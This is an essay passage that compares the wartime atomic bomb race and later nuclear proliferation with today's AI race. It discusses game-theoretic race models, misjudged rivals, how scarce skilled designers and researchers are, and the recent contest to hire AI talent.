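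Belfield's second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the same case. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", apparently to persuade the Americans that they could not keep up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40.

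Belfield feared that well-meaning people would do the same with AI. They might believe that a dangerous rival had a real chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and call for a national sprint like the Manhattan Project. If the rival wasn't sprinting, they would only have hastened a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe. He thought the most likely case was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. Two years later, the congressional commission recommended such a project.

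He advises experts to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they recommend a sprint themselves, and to be wary of calls for secrecy. In both of his cases, secrecy protected a false belief from people who might have corrected it.

One reply, which Belfield largely concedes, is that the fear was reasonable at the time. Germany had started early, and in spring 1942 its reactor research was still about level with America's. Germany also rebuilt the Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied attacks, as a country that wanted a bomb would have done. Even a small chance of Hitler alone having atomic weapons could justify a very large effort. This reply seems right for 1942 but is much weaker for 1944, when the British had good evidence against a German bomb and the Americans were still expanding their programme.

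The Soviet Union might have built a bomb even without the Manhattan Project. It had physicists who understood the problem and a small programme by 1943. But Walker finds it hard to imagine a Soviet effort comparable to the American one without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. The Soviet programme was also partly a response to spies' reports on the Allied one. Someone would probably have built a bomb eventually. Without the fear of Germany it would have come later, perhaps in peacetime, but nobody can say whether a Soviet or American bomb in the 1950s would have made the world safer.

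Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years after the war to build a bomb, but it took four. Being sceptical about every reported race would therefore also have led to mistakes.

### A model with few teams and many

Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out more exactly when a race becomes dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

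A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

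$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

The researchers also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, $e = 1$:

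| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu = 1$ | Five teams, $\mu = 1$ | Two teams, $\mu = 2$ | Five teams, $\mu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

At $\mu = 1$, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the largest possible difference in capability. At $\mu = 2$ it gains only half that difference, so teams are less tempted to drop precautions and the race is safer. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when $\mu$ is large and teams know only their own capability. At $\mu = 10$, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

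The surprising result is that knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. A team can be careful when it knows it is far ahead, but it cuts its precautions when it knows a rival is just behind.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a two-country version. A country whose score is higher by $d$ wins with probability

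$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-md)}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. With $d = 0.5$, the leader wins 62% of the time at $m = 1$ and 95% of the time at $m = 6$. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and countries are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two once $m$ exceeds about 6.

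One account suggests that the bomb race became more decisive as uncertainty about critical mass shrank, because governments could then see what extra money would achieve. This is plausible, but the account's example of the resulting danger is less convincing. Teller had worried in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the account cites the American decision to go ahead with the first test as a case of speed winning over safety, partly because of uncertainty about Germany. But by the time of the test, calculations had made the danger look very improbable, and Germany had already surrendered.

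*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker country holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker one is fairly close, it uses the technology early, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the weaker country draws level. Hatz summarises this as a warning about closely matched competitors, but the dangerous rival in the model is a capable one that is still behind.

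### What scarce scientists change

None of these models includes scientists, but a scarcity of them would affect several of the models' variables. If few people can do the work, fewer teams can enter, which usually lowers the risk. If most of those people join one team, its lead grows, and it can take more precautions without falling behind. When a scientist changes sides, the gap changes by twice their contribution, because one team loses what the other gains. Armstrong and colleagues can't represent this because they draw each team's capability independently.

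Scarcity also makes mistakes about a rival more likely, because it is easy to judge a rival by counting its famous scientists. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability. If $e = 1$ and the true lead is 0.8, the leader should accept a 20% risk of disaster. If it overrates the rival's scientists and believes its lead is only 0.2, it accepts an 80% risk. This example goes beyond the published model, in which nobody holds false beliefs, but it roughly matches Belfield's worry.

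The models also leave out the more basic uncertainty about whether a rival exists, since every team in them is already racing for the same prize. In 1942, neither the United States nor Germany could be sure that the other was in the race. A team without a rival has no reason to take any risk, so a team that wrongly believes it has one takes all of its risk needlessly.

### Is China racing for AGI?

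There is now the same uncertainty about China. On one reading, the Chinese government mainly wants AI for the economy. The "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims to put AI to use in industry, science, consumer products and public services. It sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and does not make AGI the goal.

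On the other reading, China is racing for AGI as well. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba described a path to superintelligence. But companies' goals are weak evidence of what the state will fund. American companies announced that they were pursuing AGI long before the US government showed much interest.

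The published plans fit the economic reading better, but they don't rule out a secret project. Much of what China does would fit either reading, because a country that wants AI in its factories also needs advanced chips and good researchers. Better evidence of a sprint would be a large amount of compute with no visible commercial use, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Belfield recommends watching for both.

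Governments can also ask each other. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the two sides would hold their next exchange by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two governments may not yet agree on what they are discussing. Talks can help if each side gives the other information it can check, not just hints like those Heisenberg gave Bohr in 1941.

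### Can published models prevent the same mistake?

In one respect, the United States and China know far more about each other's AI than the wartime powers knew about each other's nuclear research. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run the same tests on it as on an American model. Allied scientists could not test a German reactor in 1942. An American official who overrates Chinese AI because of a few famous researchers can at least compare the models they have released with American ones.

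These comparisons cover only what companies choose to release. A company may keep a better model private, and a government project might never publish anything. Physicists also published freely in early 1939, and the Allies lost track of German work only when governments took over the research. Test scores also don't show whether a government intends to speed up development.

Accurate scores will not always calm people down either. If they show a wide gap, the leader has room to slow down and the other side may give up. If they show a narrow gap, and both governments believe that a small lead will decide the outcome, the models predict that each will take more risks than if it didn't know the gap.

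## How long did the shortage of bomb designers last?

In August 1945, everyone who had designed a working atomic bomb had done it for the Manhattan Project. Four years later the Soviet Union had a bomb too. Its physicists had worked on the science since the middle of the war, with help from spies, and after that their biggest delays came from finding uranium and building plants. The shortage of people who could design a bomb at all therefore ended quickly, but people who could design a good one and judge in advance whether it would work stayed rare for decades.

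### The forecasts of 1945

As soon as the war ended, Americans began to guess how long they would be the only country with the bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. Each rested on judgments about how hard a bomb was to build and how capable the Soviet Union was.

| Forecaster | Date | Time until a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 3 years for the science and 5 for industry with a major effort; 7–10 at a peacetime pace |
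| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5–20 years |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15–20 years, "more likely the latter" |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | At least 4 years, and perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

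The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves had raised his estimate of how long another country would need from ten years at most to fifteen or twenty within about two months, though under different conditions. In October he said the time depended on how hard a country tried and how little it cared about security, while in November he assumed complete secrecy. (Time's *Science* pages reported his Senate figure as 20 to 60 years, which doesn't match the testimony that Gordin quotes.) The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union, scoffed at Groves and thought the Russians might need only three years.

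Many physicists gave shorter forecasts because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as anyone at Los Alamos. A team at RAND, an American research institute, later found good evidence of the Soviet physicists' ability. According to Time, the team concluded from papers published in 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was then as advanced as any in the world. Leningrad also had the first working cyclotron on the European continent.

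Some physicists overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that it would not have one "for a long time to come", and admitted six years later that this had been "a bad guess". Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait, and that the shorter predictions were more accurate.

The physicists were also somewhat lucky. Few forecasters said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stock of bombs, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. One of the CIA's two dates was five years after Hiroshima, and the other was five years after the forecast itself. Intelligence analysts conceded in an early estimate, quoted in a history published by the CIA, that a forecast ten years ahead "obviously cannot be based on evidence".

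### Ore and industry

Unlike most other forecasters, Groves knew that the United States and Britain had set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy up the world's uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

In a secret letter written four months after Hiroshima, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the world's uranium output at the time. Gordin describes this as 97% of the world's known uranium, but Groves's figure covers only output. The Trust's countries held just 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The rest lay in the Soviet Union and Argentina. Minutes published by the State Department record the view that these deposits would need a revolution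 in extraction methods. Groves thought the Soviet Union could probably not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

Stalin did disregard them. He sent prospectors across Central Asia, took heavy industry from the countries his army occupied, and made an impoverished population bear the expense. Gordin concludes that Groves correctly identified the obstacles that slowed the Soviet project most, but judged them by what an ordinary government could do.

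Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry came partly from American businessmen. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what they told Groves in May and June 1945. An official of DuPont, the company that built Hanford, recalled that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death". He didn't think the country had enough capable men to build or run a plant to make bomb material. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build something like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant, one of the types used to separate uranium-235 at Oak Ridge.

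Carpenter's estimate was quite good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, using plutonium, so it didn't have to wait for a uranium separation plant. Groves's longer forecasts make more sense for a country that had to reproduce the whole American programme. In June 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under ten years even with a complete set of blueprints. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one would.

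### What the spies supplied

The Soviet Union had more good physicists than its bomb programme used. The Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in 1940, but the German invasion interrupted the work the next year. When work resumed in 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the programme had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium.

By then the most useful spy reports were already arriving. In September 1941 John Cairncross, secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists were first hearing its conclusions. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, joined the British programme in 1941, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, and passed on extensive technical information from both. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, independently described the plutonium bomb and how plutonium was purified.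 David Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, also supplied information. Ord cites an estimate that Soviet intelligence received 10,000 typed pages in all. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, because they found appeals to the good of the world more effective.

Two short pieces of news in March 1943 may have mattered more than most of those pages. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were evenly mixed. They had correctly worked out that these would need enriched uranium, so they thought a reactor was out of reach. Then spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Kurchatov's group looked at uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the lattice that Fermi and Szilard had chosen. The second piece of news was that a reactor would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Like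 Frisch and Peierls, the Soviet physicists could do the work once someone had shown them which question to ask.

The detailed descriptions of the bomb were less urgent. When Fuchs handed over his fullest account in October 1945, the Soviet Union had no plutonium to put in one. If designing the bomb still needs $D$ years and producing the material needs $M$ years, and both go on at once, the bomb takes

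$$T = \max(D, M)$$

years. Stolen drawings reduce $D$, which saves nothing while $M$ is larger. News about reactors and plutonium reduced $M$.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord traces the two-year figure to the writer Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. The estimate assumes that they wouldn't have thought of it themselves in those 29 months, though physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain all had. It also assumes that 20 scientists with hardly any uranium could make good use of the extra time. The saving may well have been closer to one year than two. By Kurchatov's account, the uranium that Soviet troops seized in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, roughly as much time as the spying may have saved.

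Even with the plans, the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Soviet engineers had to reinvent practices the Americans had already worked out, because the documents did not convey them.

### What the United States gave away

The bombing of Hiroshima told every government that an atomic bomb was possible. Suppose a programme costs $C$, and a bomb would be worth $V$ to the government paying for it, but there is only a probability $q$ that the programme can produce one. The gamble is worth taking if

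$$qV > C$$

If the probability of success $q$ is 0.2, the bomb has to be worth more than five times the cost of the programme. After Hiroshima, $q$ was close to 1 for any country with the industry to build a bomb, so the bomb only had to be worth more than the programme cost. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately. Soviet scientists already had good evidence from spies, but politicians found the destruction of a city much more convincing.

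On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the project, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it because he knew his scientists would soon leave for universities and start talking about their work. The report showed them which subjects they could discuss, and made it easier to prosecute anyone who went further. It described uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production in general terms, and omitted implosion.

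The Smyth Report mostly confirmed what spies had told the Soviets, which was useful because spies aren't always right. The first printing included a sentence about a problem in running reactors that the censors had meant to leave out, and they cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed the deletion.

Other readers of the Smyth Report worked out more than Groves had intended. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, four of them graduate students, who had worked on radar during the war. In the autumn of 1945 they set out to show that there was no secret to keep. They gave each other seminars based on the Smyth Report and prewar papers, and wrote up their notes as a book. It contained the basic idea of implosion, which remained secret until 1951. An official accused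 them of having seen secret reports because they knew the word "implosion", and they replied that it was in the dictionary.

Groves made them drop the section. They had the idea but not a working design, and they may have picked up hints from friends who had been at Los Alamos. But they had reached one of the ideas Groves most wanted to protect after only a few months of part-time work.

### Britain, France and China

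Ord lists when the first five nuclear powers tested a fission bomb and then a fusion bomb, the more powerful kind that joins light nuclei together:

| Country | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 (partly fusion in 1953) |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 |

Having experienced designers evidently did not determine which country was second to build the bomb. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, and Fuchs returned to work in Britain, while the Soviet Union had only his documents and reports. Yet Britain took three years longer to build a bomb. A 1946 American law had cut it off from further help, and it had to recreate much of the Manhattan Project itself.

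The dates depend partly on when each government decided to try, so they are a poor guide to how long the physics took to learn. Build times are a better clue. Gordin observes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years. Scientists in every later programme knew from the start that a bomb would work, and in most programmes they could also read a large open literature. If a shortage of ideas had caused most of the American delay, at least one later programme should have been quicker.

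### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American weapons laboratories, tested how much of the designers' knowledge was still scarce. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked a few newly trained physicists to design a bomb without any secret information. American officials had been worrying about which countries might get the bomb next, and they spoke of the "Nth country problem" after France tested one and became the fourth nuclear power.

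The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment. Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started in spring 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use libraries, published reports and the laboratory's computers. The physicists and the supervising committee communicated only in writing, so that no one could give away answers through facial expressions. The managers expected the work to take one year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort.

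The physicists chose a plutonium bomb over the simpler uranium type, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, said that a real government might care more about quick results.

Accounts of the experiment usually overstate how certain it is that the design would have worked. According to Dobson, after the last briefing in 1968 the veteran designer James Frank told the young physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A State Department announcement called the design workable. But the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Eby and Germain's finding that better calculations disagreed with the newcomers' numbers, and that the newcomers' confidence in the size of the explosion was "unwarranted". Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum also quotes, notes that the summary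 report doesn't imply that anyone except the young physicists expected the bomb to perform as designed. The government has blacked out most of the technical evidence, so outsiders can't determine whether it would have.

At the least, a few able beginners could produce a plausible design that experienced people had to take seriously. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb could work and could read twenty years of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. By 1964 the United States alone had many people as well qualified as they were.

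### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

By contrast, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of weapons design that it depends on tacit knowledge. People learn this kind of skill by practice and contact because documents do not fully convey it. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill would die with them, and nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Later generations could build them again, but would have to relearn much of the work by trial and error. A summary in The Independent says that rebuilding them would be much harder than people commonly think.

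The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives the example of Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which published many papers on the cyclotron in the 1930s. Other laboratories still often could not build one without hiring someone who had worked at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a Berkeley graduate.

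Weapons designers seem to be similar. Dennis reports that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer. Even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people who could reliably judge what a small change in a design would do. Assume, for illustration, that each works for 30 years once trained. Keeping 50 of them then takes

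$$\frac{50}{30} \approx 1.7$$

new designers a year, with about 17 in training at any time. If training stopped completely, the last of them would retire 30 years later. A country could lose the skill simply by not replacing very few people.

Livermore's own early history supports the argument. In 1964 the laboratory asked three beginners to design a bomb from library books. When it opened in 1952, its own designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

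The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. The 1952 designers were testing new designs and materials in real explosions, while the Nth Country physicists only had to design a bomb of a proven type on paper. They assumed that their imaginary country had the factories and skilled workers to make it. Their numbers may have contained errors that experience would have corrected. Most countries that want a first bomb don't need judgment as good as that of those 50 experts, who were refining weapons for a large arsenal.

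Some skills also become less tacit over time. Dennis compares them with a technique for copying DNA that only one or two gifted technicians in each laboratory could make work at first, but that laboratories now buy a machine to do. Cyclotrons also came to depend less on tacit skill, and modern electronics and computers give a new weapons programme abilities that Los Alamos had to develop for itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is strongest for knowledge that exists only inside weapons programmes. Physics, explosives engineering and metalworking would survive the end of weapons design because other industries use them.

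Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. This fits the Soviet and British cases well. A delay of a few years can still help governments that want to intervene.

### Why controls centre on fissile material

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a group of advisers, including Oppenheimer, how an international body might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) saw little hope in secrecy, since competent scientists everywhere already knew the main principles. The covering letter, which Groves signed, included an estimate of how much time other countries would save in building a bomb if they were given enough information to discuss the plan. A country that could otherwise build one in five years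 might save up to one year. A slower programme would save hardly any time, presumably because it would have to wait for plants and materials anyway.

Controlling the scientists looked no better. The advisers considered a system in which countries ran their own plants and inspectors checked that nobody was making bombs. The inspectors would have had to track where scientists, many technicians, and probably students worked. The advisers expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Tracking people would also have become harder every year, as universities trained more physicists.

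Uranium was a better target for control because nothing else in nature can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They still didn't trust inspection alone. Guarding a single diffusion plant against theft might take 300 inspectors, and rival governments would always suspect each other of cheating. They proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself, starting with the mines.

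Governments never adopted the plan, and control of the mines could not have lasted, because uranium ore turned out to be much more common than people had thought in 1945. But a bomb requires fissile material, and the plants that make it from ore are expensive to build and hard to hide. According to the National Security Archive, access to fissile material is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

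Designing a bomb was a much smaller job than making the plutonium for it, according to the figures in the Nth Country physicists' report. Their design took three person-years. The reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

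## Who are the scarce people in AI?

Estimates of how many people can build advanced AI range from a few dozen to many thousands, mostly because they cover different jobs. The number of people who could work on the atomic bomb also depended on the job. Three beginners could design a bomb on paper, but only about 50 Americans could reliably refine one.

The widest group is everyone who contributes to AI research. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) counted 15,920 researchers who submitted papers to the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. A much smaller group has trained a frontier model. That experience is hard to pick up from papers or code because it includes knowing which data a team threw away and which experiments failed, according to the Korean newspaper report *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*.

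The smallest group is the people whom other researchers credit with changing how AI is built. One is Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the structure inside most of today's language models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 of "10,000x" researchers, meaning people 10,000 times as effective as the average, but nobody has measured this. Credit goes to whoever has an idea first, and others may have the same idea soon after. Several physicists thought of plutonium independently, so someone else might have come up with the transformer a little later. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and other companies then used it without employing its inventors.

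### Where "a couple hundred people" comes from

The best-known figure for the middle group comes from Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at Databricks, an American data company. In a March 2024 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted by OODA Loop, Rao said Databricks could easily find software engineers. But he thought there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people who had trained large language models from scratch or could help solve stubborn problems, such as models generating false information. Rao was trying to hire such people, and the article mentions no count behind his number.

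The claim became firmer as others repeated it. Sloan's *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’* (2024) credits the Journal and keeps the word "might". The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?* puts what appears to be Sloan's paraphrase in quotation marks, as if Rao had said it, and doesn't name a source.

In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer suggested another common figure, asking Rao whether he would put the number of people who could build a new frontier model "under 1,000", and he said yes.

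| Date | Source of the estimate | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Rao | A couple of hundred |
| December 2024 | An interviewer, with Rao agreeing | Under 1,000 |
| May 2025 | Eight people who spoke to Reuters | A few dozen to about 1,000 |
| October 2026 | Aaron Sines, a recruiter at Razoroo | 1,000, or 2,000 at most |

These estimates are all impressions, mostly from people who hire researchers or recruit them for others. The rise over time may be real, since more companies now train large models, but the definitions also differ. Sines, for instance, counts people who can both build a large model and put it into use.

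### What author lists add

Companies' lists of contributors are better evidence, though they err the other way by including too many people. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. Stanford University's Hoover Institution found 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. These two companies alone credit more than 800 people, about four times Rao's couple of hundred.

Rao could still be right, because he would not have counted many of these contributors, such as the "infrastructure talent" who run the chips and software that a large model needs. At DeepSeek, only 31 people appear on all seven papers. If ten companies worldwide each had a core of that size, the total would be about 300. If everyone on the lists counted, ten companies would have between 3,500 and 5,000. The number of companies is a guess, but the calculation shows how Rao's estimate and one more than ten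 times larger could both describe the same industry.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks a laboratory needs even fewer people. He once said "50 to 100 people", according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*. By June 2026 he thought a dozen or a couple of dozen could be enough for a breakthrough, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026). He argues that the work needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in its head. That would be a reason to keep a team small even if thousands of people were good enough to join it. Many of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees do the work that lets a small research team concentrate on research.

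### The hiring contest

Top researchers were already well paid before Meta drove up their pay. In May 2025 Reuters reported in Gulf Times that leading OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year, and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. OpenAI had also promised $2 million retention bonuses, plus at least $20 million in shares, to a few researchers who were thinking of joining a rival.

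That June, Zuckerberg began recruiting in person. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes meetings at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new "superintelligence" laboratory. It also hired several researchers from OpenAI, including the three who had set up its Zurich office. OpenAI's research chief told staff he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Meta also needed to replace researchers it had lost, since most of those behind its original Llama model had left, according to Fortune (2025).

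The famous $100 million figure came from Altman, a competitor of Meta, who said it had offered packages of that size to some of his staff but that "none of our best people" had accepted, as The Ringer (2025) recounts. Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich researchers, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, doubted that anyone was getting such offers, and Business Insider quotes him as saying that it was "in the interest of CEOs" to claim otherwise. The best-known larger offer is the one Meta reportedly made to Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI model team, worth more than $200 million over several years. A few people seem to have been offered multi-year packages above $100 million, but signing bonuses of that size remain unproven.

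Published company accounts are more reliable. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* summarises the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. The subsidiary had an average of 110 employees and gave them £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares, about £2.3 million each. That was more than double the 2024 figure. The average includes sales, marketing and policy staff.

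Researchers kept moving in 2026. Most of the moves below come from 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

| Date | Researcher | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ruoming Pang | Apple | Meta |
| May 2026 | Andrej Karpathy | Independent; co-founder of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | John Jumper, Nobel laureate | Google | Anthropic |
| Mid-2026 | Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI |
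| July 2026 | Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI (reported) |
| August 2026 | Jeff Dean | Google | Discovery Loop, his own company |

Money did not always keep them. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back from his own start-up. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that he left less than two years later, shortly after Google cut the computing power of one of his teams. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned staff that more of the people joining the company were coming for the money and not for the mission.

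Investors paid similar prices for people who started companies. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories in two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that investors valued one of these companies at $6 billion, roughly $250 million per employee. Mirendil, whose chief executive used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind, raised $1 billion five months after its launch (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Dean's Discovery Loop, with 43 people, raised $1.2 billion (UA.News, *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*).

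### What a salary measures

Manhattan Project physicists earned modest salaries, which made it hard to see how much the project would have lost without them. In AI, high pay can make people seem harder to replace than they are.

Suppose companies A and B each have a 50% chance of being first with the next important model, and that being first is worth $V$. A researcher adds one percentage point to the chances of whichever company employs them and takes a point away from the other. A's chance is then 51% if it hires the researcher and 49% if B does. So it is worth A's while to pay up to

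$$(0.51 - 0.49)V = 0.02V$$

If $V$ is $10 billion, that comes to $200 million. These numbers are invented. In the example, one of the two companies builds the model no matter which one hires the researcher. The researcher's pay depends on how much they affect who wins, and hardly at all on whether others could do the work without them.

A race also raises pay in other ways. Most people with the right experience already have good jobs at a rival, so a company has to outbid their employer. The company may also want to learn what they know about the rival's failed experiments. And it can't wait a year for a promising newcomer to learn the job if it might lose its lead in the meantime.

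High pay shows that a company could not quickly find someone equally good for less, which is a real shortage. But the claim that nobody else could do the work is much stronger, and testing it requires looking at what happens to the technology when the best people are elsewhere.

### How long does a lead last?

The lead on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. If a few irreplaceable people made the best models, the company that employed them should have stayed ahead until they left.

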